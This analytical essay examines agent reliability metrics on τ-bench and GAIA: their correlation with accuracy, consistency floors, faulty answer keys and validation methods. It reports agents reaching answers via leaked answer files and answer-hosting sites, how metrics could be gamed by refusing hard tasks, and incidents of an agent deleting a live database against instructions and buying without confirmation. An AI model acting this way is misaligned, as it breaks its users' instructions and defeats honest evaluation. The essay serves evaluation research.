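The protocol calls for five runs per task, but most of the revised τ-bench figures fit three runs per task. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5%, which is 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130, and no number of successes in 130 runs gives 79.5%. With three runs, the distance from a perfect outcome score is on average a third too small, compared with a fifth for five runs.

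The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better). It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare but severe harm. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

### A score that follows accuracy

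The table gives the linear correlation of each metric with accuracy across the 15 agents, calculated from the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks.

| Metric | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| 1 − Brier | 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Calibration | 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Compliance | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.94 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.82 |
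| Outcome consistency | 0.43 | −0.11 to 0.77 |
| Resource consistency | 0.41 | −0.13 to 0.76 |
| Robustness, all three | 0.31 | −0.24 to 0.71 |
| Trajectory, by sequence | 0.26 | −0.29 to 0.68 |
| Trajectory, by distribution | 0.16 | −0.38 to 0.62 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.12 | −0.41 to 0.60 |

The intervals are calculated as if the models were unrelated, but the models come from only three companies, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, the overall score clearly follows accuracy. A straight-line fit on accuracy alone predicts the score to within 0.03 for 13 of the 15 agents.

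Most of the link between accuracy and the overall score comes from the Brier score. Ten extra points of accuracy are associated with an overall score about 0.026 higher, with 0.020 of that from the Brier score, 0.004 from consistency and 0.002 from robustness. The three parts are weighted equally, but the Brier score varies much more across the agents. Its standard deviation is 0.13, about three times that of the other two, so it largely determines the ranking.

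A reviewer of the study's first version on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked for this kind of analysis, worried that if consistent models are also better calibrated, the overall score counts one property twice. That problem looks mild, since the correlation is 0.42 between consistency and the Brier score, 0.29 between robustness and the Brier score, and 0.18 between consistency and robustness. The overall score's correlation with accuracy is much higher, at 0.92. Replacing the Brier score with discrimination would lower it to about 0.71 and more than halve the rate at which the score rises with accuracy.

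The two benchmarks also give different pictures. (The τ-bench column is partly worked out from other figures, by doubling an agent's average and subtracting its GAIA score.)

| Correlation with accuracy | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 1 − Brier | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Discrimination | −0.32 | 0.83 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Robustness, all three | 0.39 | 0.13 |

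Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures, has no clear link with accuracy on GAIA, but on τ-bench the more accurate agents were also much better at it. The τ-bench link was weaker among the 13 agents in the study's first version (rank correlation 0.55), so it depends a good deal on which models are included.

### Has reliability really fallen behind?

The study's main finding is that reliability lags behind accuracy. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a company blog post about the study's first version, reports that GAIA accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03, a sevenfold gap.

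That comparison assumes that 0.1 on one scale means as much as 0.1 on the other. In an earlier set of GAIA results that Princeton published for 12 agents, each additional ten points of accuracy went with an overall reliability score about 0.0145 higher. At that rate, a 21-point gain in accuracy predicts a 0.03 rise in reliability, which is what causaLens reports. The score changes so little partly because robustness makes up a third of it and was already close to its ceiling for most agents.

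The finding that consistency has changed little still holds. But the gap between the two slopes can't show that developers have neglected reliability, because a score built this way would rise slowly whatever they did.

### How much of the rise is arithmetic?

Outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the overall score and the Brier score makes up a third. Both can change when only accuracy changes. The next table assumes that an agent succeeds at the same rate on every task and that its robustness, action patterns and resource use stay the same.

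| Change in the agent | Outcome consistency | 1 − Brier | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90%, always states its true accuracy (A to C) | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.76 to 0.91 | +0.12 |
| 20% to 80%, always states its true accuracy | 0.36 to 0.36 | 0.84 to 0.84 | 0 |
| 20% to 80%, always claims certainty | 0.36 to 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.80 | +0.20 |

Turning A into C raises the overall score by 0.12, two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst of the 15 real agents (0.87 and 0.69). A much larger improvement in accuracy, from 20% to 80%, can leave the score unchanged, because an agent that fails consistently and admits it also scores well on both metrics.

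The real agents' average accuracies run from 16.7% to 80.0%, so the lower two rows are the relevant ones. Those rows differ in whether agents are honest about failure, and the weak agents mostly were not. The three agents with accuracies below 30% have Brier scores of 0.43, 0.46 and 0.59. Each would have scored 0.80 or more by stating its own accuracy every time. Across all 15 agents, the Brier score is about 0.06 higher for each additional ten percentage points of accuracy. The increase would be 0.10 for agents that always claimed certainty, while agents that always stated their accuracy would show no steady rise over this range.

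So the overall score rises mainly because overconfident agents have fewer failures to be wrong about.

The same mechanism may explain why the gains were larger on τ-bench than on GAIA. Overconfidence makes the overall score rise faster with accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues report severe overconfidence from every agent on τ-bench and noticeably better calibration on GAIA. Their own explanation is also plausible. They suggest that reliability is harder to achieve on GAIA because its tasks send agents onto the unpredictable open web, while τ-bench is a closed simulation.

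The figures fit this second explanation well. A ten-point increase in accuracy is associated with an increase in the overall score of about 0.033 on τ-bench and 0.018 on GAIA. The Brier score contributes 0.028 of the τ-bench increase and 0.012 of the GAIA increase, which accounts for the whole difference between the two benchmarks. If this explanation is right, reliability appears to improve more in τ-bench's closed simulation because agents there are worse at judging themselves.

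Compliance, which isn't part of the overall score, also follows accuracy. Double counting of wrong refunds probably explains some of this, but not all of it. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that the agent broke a rule on 64% of its tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. But in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the figure is 5%, slightly better than GPT-5.5's, even though GPT-5.2 is 19 points less accurate.

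### Are smaller models more consistent?

Princeton University reports that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. The *Provider* page for Google has scores for two pairs of models that can be used to check this. Flash is the smaller and cheaper model in each pair.

| Pair | Benchmark | Accuracy, Flash and Pro | Outcome consistency, Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | GAIA | 46.7%, 52.5% | 0.73, 0.73 |
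| Gemini 2.5 | τ-bench | 59.0%, 71.8% | 0.73, 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 79.2%, 76.2% | 0.84, 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 80.8%, 82.1% | 0.86, 0.79 |

Flash ties or wins every comparison, which supports the claim, but the margins are tiny. With three runs per task, a τ-bench task with mixed results lowers the average by 0.034, so a gap of 0.07 amounts to two tasks out of 26. Also, only the Pro models ran without the temperature set to zero. On the combined consistency score, which includes actions and resources, Flash wins only one of the four comparisons.

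A larger problem is that outcome consistency has a floor that rises as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction, so very inaccurate agents get a high score for failing every time. On GAIA, outcome consistency has a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy but 0.55 with accuracy's distance from 50%. The intraclass correlation (ICC) removes the floor and can be calculated directly from the published accuracy and outcome consistency.

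| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Implied ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Claude 3 Haiku ties for the highest outcome consistency of all 15 agents on GAIA, but its ICC is below their average of 0.69.

Across the 15 agents, the implied ICC correlates with accuracy at 0.52 on GAIA (interval 0.01 to 0.82) and about 0.35 on τ-bench (−0.20 to 0.73). If anything, more accurate agents are somewhat more consistent once the floor is removed. Independent evidence is mixed. In Mustahsan and colleagues' results, the correlation is also positive on GAIA but slightly negative on FRAMES. Because the ICC depends on the mix of tasks, these results don't settle whether more accurate agents are more consistent.

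The floor can also explain why consistency usually rose or fell steadily as GAIA tasks got harder, depending on the model. This puzzled the researchers, who had expected a U-shape across the three difficulty levels, with easy tasks always solved, hard tasks always failed and medium tasks solved some of the time. A single agent may cover only one side of the U. For example, a weak agent with accuracies of 40%, 20% and 5% on the three levels has a floor that rises from 0.04 to 0.36 to 0.81. A strong agent with accuracies of 90%, 75% and 55% has a floor that falls from 0.64 to 0.25 to 0.01.

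### Two versions of the results

The first version of the study covered 14 models and 18 months of releases. For the final version, the researchers dropped five of those models, added six, and corrected the outcome consistency formula. They also repaired the GAIA scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it in a loop.

Before the repairs, according to Princeton's account, agents could reach the correct answers in three ways. The folder holding a task's input file also held its answer, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. An agent that finds the answer this way will tend to succeed every time and report high confidence, which raises accuracy, consistency and the Brier score together.

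The same audit found that agents failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold was missing a software component. Each of those tasks still counted as perfectly consistent.

The researchers say their general conclusion still holds after all this, and the published results support them. The correlation between overall reliability and accuracy on GAIA fell from 0.81 for the 12 agents in the earlier results to 0.76 for the 15 in the final ones. On τ-bench it fell from 0.92 to 0.91.

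The researchers add that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, that depends on which predecessor is meant. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability score of 0.79. Only one agent in Princeton HAL's GAIA results matches the other figures published for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, and it scored 0.72 with an accuracy of 33.2%. Compared with that agent, GPT-5.5 gained 0.07 in reliability and almost 30 percentage points in accuracy, which is very close to the usual rate at which reliability rises with accuracy across all the models. The researchers presumably meant the reasoning version of GPT-5.2.

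The case of Opus 4.7 is odder. Rabanser and colleagues single out Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA and describe Opus 4.7 as the only consistently under-confident model. The two agents that fit these descriptions have these scores:

| GAIA | Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness | 1 − Brier | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Opus 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Probably Opus 4.7 | 73.3% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

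If the match is right, the newer model is more accurate, just as consistent and more robust, but it loses its lead because its confidence estimates are too low. With its predecessor's Brier score, it would have scored 0.88, the highest on the benchmark. The formula gives a result of "no more reliable", which is a strange summary of that change.

### Faulty answer keys

The 24 airline tasks left out of the clean τ-bench set are faulty in several ways. According to Princeton HAL, some answer keys have the wrong passenger details, and some require the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Other tasks concern dates that have already passed. Before the final version, the researchers scored 13 agents on both the full set and the 26 clean tasks, so comparing the results shows how much the errors affected the scores. The table gives averages calculated from Princeton HAL's two sets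 of results, which use the first outcome consistency formula.

| Average of 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 1 − Brier | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Discrimination | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The agents' overall reliability rose by 0.04, although the agents themselves had not changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out 11 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved on it by the same amount on GAIA.

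Rabanser and colleagues explain the gain in calibration by pointing to agents that solve a task, report high confidence, and then lose marks to a wrong key. The size of the gain fits overconfident agents, whose calibration scores rise almost in step with accuracy. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68. In *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, they are 67.7% and 0.81, so accuracy rose by 16 points and calibration by 0.13. ("Xhigh" is the model's highest reasoning setting.)

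Average discrimination barely moved, which counts in the metric's favor. The unchanged consistency score is less reassuring, because consistency metrics can't detect wrong answer keys. An agent that correctly follows policy on every run will fail a task with a wrong key every time, and so receive full marks for outcome consistency. A benchmark can therefore be badly wrong and still produce steady-looking results.

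### What is left after accuracy

The overall score doesn't follow accuracy perfectly, and the exceptions could be informative. One agent has an average accuracy of 50.3% and an overall score of 0.80, while another has 52.8% and 0.73. The less accurate agent has a higher robustness score (0.99 against 0.85) and a better Brier score. Agents with nearly the same overall score can also differ on individual metrics. The three most accurate agents all have accuracies of 79–80% and overall scores of 0.84–0.86, but their discrimination scores are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54. A score of 0.54 means that the agent's confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check.

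Differences like these matter more if they reflect a lasting trait of the agent. We can test this roughly with the two benchmarks. For each one, we can fit a line that predicts the overall reliability score from accuracy, then measure how far each agent is above or below the line. If the score captures a general trait beyond accuracy, agents above the line on GAIA should tend to be above it on τ-bench too.

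The overall scores on the two benchmarks correlate at about 0.58. The distances from the line correlate at about 0.12, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well below the line on both benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are below it on GAIA and above it on τ-bench. Rounding in the published scores adds some noise, and 15 agents are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, accuracy seems to explain most of the agreement between the two benchmarks.

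Prompt robustness does no better, with a correlation of about −0.09 between the two benchmarks. The Princeton researchers give a reason to expect some mismatch. A reworded request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start a completely different web search. An agent's prompt robustness score may therefore reflect the combination of agent and benchmark more than the agent alone. The researchers also warn that reliability profiles depend heavily on the type of task and that scores from a single benchmark can mislead.

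The scaffold may matter as much as the task. The researchers used one scaffold per benchmark and expect that others could give qualitatively different profiles. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents. The reviewer on PREreview points out that practitioners make agents more reliable mainly through retries, fallback behavior and human checkpoints, all of which belong to the scaffold. A company that adds a checking step to its agent may therefore learn little from a score measured without one.

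The safety scores also depend on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which judged whether the agents broke rules. The same reviewer calls this a recursive problem, since the judge's own reliability is unknown. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and want to add safety metrics that people have checked or that need no judge. Until then, a difference of one or two points in compliance between two recent models could come from the judge as easily as from the agents.

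## Is independence from accuracy enough to make a metric good?

Prompt robustness has the weakest correlation with accuracy of any metric in Princeton's results, at 0.12, so it is the most successful metric if the goal is independence from accuracy. But an agent's prompt robustness on GAIA also doesn't predict its prompt robustness on τ-bench, and random scores would produce the same pattern.

Suppose someone rolls a die for each agent and calls the result its reliability. Any roll can occur at any accuracy, and across many agents the rolls don't correlate with accuracy. The rolls are therefore independent of accuracy in both of these senses, and they fail as a metric only because they add no information.

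### Noise looks like independence

Random error in a metric lowers its correlation with everything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of the metric × repeatability of accuracy)

Repeatability is the share of the differences between agents that would reappear in a second round of testing. Psychologists call it reliability, which would be confusing here. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a repeatability of 0.40, whose scores can't correlate with anything above √0.40, or 0.63.

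A metric that measures only accuracy, with added noise, can therefore appear to measure a separate trait. The hypothetical metrics below show how more rounds of testing reveal this, assuming that accuracy itself is measured without error.

| Metric | Repeatability of one round | Correlation with accuracy, one round | Average of 4 rounds | Average of 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
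| Noisy copy of accuracy | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Separate trait | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

After one round, the second and third metrics look equally independent of accuracy, and both have correlations with it below the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as low. Averaging K rounds raises a repeatability of r to Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r), so four rounds raise the noisy metric's repeatability from 0.20 to 0.50. Its correlation with accuracy rises towards the true value of 0.80, while the correlation for the metric that measures a separate trait hardly changes.

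Researchers can also try to correct the correlation by dividing it by the square root in the formula, as Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, but this can produce values that are impossible for a correlation. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) used two training runs to correlate two scores for how hard an image is to learn, within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1. The largest was about 24,000, because an estimated repeatability near zero makes the divisor tiny.

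Their remedy is to correct only when both repeatabilities are clearly above zero, and then to divide by cautious upper estimates of them. In simulations with low repeatability and 50 items, no correction was made under this rule 87% of the time. With 15 agents tested twice, both repeatability estimates would have to exceed about 0.5 before the correction could be applied. With so few agents, running more tests is better than applying the correction.

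Repeating the same tasks exposes only errors that change from round to round, so it can't reveal wrong answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which introduced platinum benchmarks, found that faulty labels and questions caused most of the apparent errors on most of the older benchmarks. A second round should therefore include new tasks as well as new runs. For prompt robustness, new rewordings of the GAIA tasks would help show whether the scores are noise or reflect a real trait that matters only on GAIA.

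Repeatability isn't enough either. The number of letters in an agent's name is repeatable and probably unrelated to accuracy, but it doesn't measure reliability. Stronger evidence for a metric is that two different tests of the same trait agree. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often fail this check. Modeling a separate ability for each benchmark improved prediction by 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety label, compared with 0.012 for pairs that shared a capability label. They caution that this may be because a concept like bias has many aspects, not because the tests are poorly designed. Consistency may also have several aspects. According to *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent can repeat itself on one task and still lack a coherent strategy across different tasks.

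### The agent that always fails

An agent that refuses every request and reports 0% confidence would have perfect consistency, calibration and Brier scores, and would never break a rule.

For an agent that refuses every task, only robustness is undefined, and one success is enough to define it. An agent that always solves one of 26 tasks under all conditions, with 100% confidence, and refuses the other 25 would have an accuracy of 3.8% and an overall reliability score of 1.00, compared with 0.87 for the best of Princeton's 15 real agents.

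Changing the formulas wouldn't help. If a metric is variation independent of accuracy, a perfect score has to be attainable at 3.8%.

Milder versions occur in practice. Some models became more consistent as GAIA tasks got harder. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that consistent behavior usually went with correct answers, but on the 36 hardest questions the relationship reversed for three of the four models. A model that repeats the same actions may have settled on a mistake.

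Pan and colleagues argue that an agent which recognizes a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person has behaved reliably. That is sensible for a single request, but if a metric counts such handoffs as reliable, a developer could raise an agent's score by training it to refuse anything difficult. Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that developers can game reliability metrics.

One remedy is to require a minimum accuracy. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, suggests that companies set thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent leaves testing. The agent that solves one task would pass all four, so the list needs a threshold for accuracy too. A leaderboard can avoid a cutoff by printing accuracy beside every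 reliability score. Any single cutoff would be arbitrary there, since an agent at 49% is hardly different from one at 51%.

### Classical reliability includes success

The classical engineering definition of reliability is the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions. It avoids this problem because an agent that always fails has a reliability of zero.

For an agent, the period could be a number of requests. The chance of handling ten random requests in a row without failure is 0.6% for Agents A and B, which both have 60% accuracy, and 35% for Agent C, which has 90%. But the definition also includes the conditions of use, and these can separate A from B. B's owner can restrict it to the 60 tasks that it always solves, making it 100% reliable under those conditions, while no such restriction helps A. An engineer could therefore argue that accuracy under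 well-chosen conditions already serves the purpose of a consistency metric.

Rabanser and colleagues replied that agents lack an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of requests and fixed conditions of use. The mix alone can greatly change the failure rate. An agent that succeeds on 95% of simple requests and 50% of complex ones fails 95 times in 1,000 if a tenth of its requests are complex, and 275 times if half are. They added that software reliability engineering also began with simple measurements, such as defect counts, and developed formal models later.

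The reply is convincing for a general assistant on the open web but weaker for an airline's refund agent, whose owner has a written policy and a log of past requests. Pan and colleagues think engineers can adapt the classical methods now. They would tie each claim to a stated definition of failure and set of conditions, and measure use in units such as hours of work or tool calls. They would also retest whenever the model, prompt or tools change, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

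### What a buyer needs and what a funder needs

Someone choosing an agent has to consider success and reliability together. Suppose each success saves a company $5, and a failure costs nothing if the agent flags it, because a person takes over. A version of A that flags all its failures is worth 0.6 × $5 = $3.00 per request. If C flags none of its failures and each one costs $20, C is worth 0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $20 = $2.50 per request. If each failure costs $10 instead, C is worth $3.50 and becomes the better choice.

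The two agents break even when a failure costs $15. A leaderboard with fixed weights can't rank them correctly both for companies whose failures cost more than that and for companies whose failures cost less. Separate metrics let each company apply its own costs, but the company still has to combine them into one figure. For a company that needs every run to succeed, pass^k may be that figure, even though it depends heavily on accuracy.

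Ren and colleagues have a different user in mind. They point out that benchmarks influence where funding and research effort go. If a safety score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer gets credit for work it would have done anyway. Safety researchers may also spend years on a problem that larger models would have solved without them.

A milder solution is to keep the correlated metric and agree to use it only for comparing methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt such agreements last. Image recognition researchers had robustness measures that adjusted for ordinary accuracy, but later work returned to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues would rather build the adjustment into the metric.

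A buyer doesn't care why an agent's failures became rarer, so the incentive argument isn't a reason to hide accuracy from buyers. The cause matters a lot to a research funder, but a correlation between accuracy and reliability among existing models is imperfect evidence that scaling will fix a problem, since large budgets may explain both. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

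### Do reliability metrics predict failures in use?

The most direct evidence that a metric matters would be that it predicts failures outside the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues look back at three well-known incidents and name the metrics that could have been used to predict them.

| System | What happened | Proposed warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding assistant | It deleted a live database despite instructions not to | Harm severity, prompt robustness |
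| OpenAI's Operator | It bought something without the user's confirmation | Compliance, trajectory consistency |
| New York City's chatbot | It gave businesses illegal advice | Calibration, outcome consistency |

They conclude that testing could have identified each weakness before release. But they didn't test these three systems, and they chose the metrics after learning what had gone wrong. With twelve metrics to choose from, at least one will usually seem to fit a failure. If each metric had an independent one-in-five chance of looking poor for a harmless agent, 93% of harmless agents would have at least one poor score.

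Some of the matches don't fit the published formulas. Prompt robustness compares success rates, so it doesn't measure whether an agent keeps obeying a ban on deleting data. An agent that always buys without asking has perfect trajectory consistency. According to Princeton University, the New York chatbot gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question. If all ten answers were wrong, its success rate on that question was zero and its outcome consistency was a perfect 1.

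Compliance and harm severity are more plausible metrics because they measure harmful behavior directly. But a test could have caught the Replit failure only if it gave the agent a chance to delete something important.

Incident reports alone can't settle the question, because they rarely record how much an agent was used. Five incidents would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but perhaps not in a million. Pan and colleagues therefore use such reports to classify causes but don't calculate failure rates from them. The Princeton researchers want a reporting system like aviation's, in which each incident is labeled with a category such as "consistency" or "predictability". Researchers could use that system to test the metrics only if companies also reported how many tasks their agents attempted.

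Forecasts made before the outcome is known are better evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that has a new model continue a random sample of real conversations and counts the unwanted behavior. The researchers compared predicted and actual rates for 60 combinations of behavior and release across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made the GPT-5.4 forecast without seeing the outcome.

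When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat a test built from deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 comparisons and the assumption of no change in 8 of 11. When the rate changed less, it beat the difficult-prompt test in only 2 of 5 comparisons and the no-change assumption in only 3 of 9. So a new metric has to be compared with a very simple forecast, the previous version's failure rate.

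Tests designed to provoke failures are less suited to this. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports defects in 41.79% of 10,000 conversation turns, but warns that these turns contained traps and that the figure does not estimate the failure rate in normal use.

Even a correct prediction may not help. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines the problem of predictors that only recognize hard tasks. An owner can't use such a predictor to decide which run of a task to stop. Intervening in a run can also do harm. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), interventions based on accurate predictors lowered performance by up to 26 percentage points.

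Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its runs, and a monitor interrupts three-quarters of the failing runs and a quarter of the successful ones. If interruption rescues half of the failing runs it stops and ruins half of the successful ones it stops, the success rate gains 7.5 percentage points and loses 10, so it falls to 77.5%.

None of these studies tests whether a benchmark score for consistency, robustness or confidence predicts failures in use better than accuracy does.

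### A test procedure for a new metric

The steps below use a made-up metric, the repeat-failure rate, which is the chance that an agent fails a task again after failing it once. The agent's owner would want to know this rate when deciding whether to retry a failed task.

1. Simulate agents with known success rates. At each accuracy, include one agent with the same rate on every task, one that always or never succeeds on each task, and several in between. Use as many tasks and runs as the real test will have. Agent A's true repeat-failure rate is 0.40, but squaring its observed failure rates over five runs gives about 0.52. Counting pairs of separate runs removes this error.

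2. Plot the lowest and highest attainable scores at each accuracy. The repeat-failure rate can always reach 1, but its minimum is 0.80 at 20% accuracy, 0.40 at 60% and 0.10 at 90%. Weak agents will therefore tend to score higher. Rescaling the metric to run from this minimum to 1 turns it into the intraclass correlation, which depends on the mix of tasks.

3. Repeat the measurement, first with new runs and then with new tasks. If the agents' scores in the two rounds are unrelated, the metric is mostly noise. Report settings that users would name separately, because averaging can hide a reversal. Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points on science questions with no solved examples in the prompt, and lost by 16.6 points with two.

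4. Report the correlation with accuracy and its interval. Calculate accuracy and the metric from different runs, since one lucky run can affect both. In a simulation by Li and Ni, errors that correlated at 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. To calculate the interval, resample whole families of models, as Desai and colleagues did. Even with 15 unrelated agents, an observed correlation of zero has an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. Ruling out a correlation of 0.4 would take at least 25.

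5. Check prediction on new data. Fix the formula, write down a forecast for each agent, and only then collect the results. For the repeat-failure rate, the forecast would be how often a retry succeeds. Compare it with forecasts based on accuracy alone and on the previous version's record. This takes a lot of data when failures are rare. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 tasks per agent, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.
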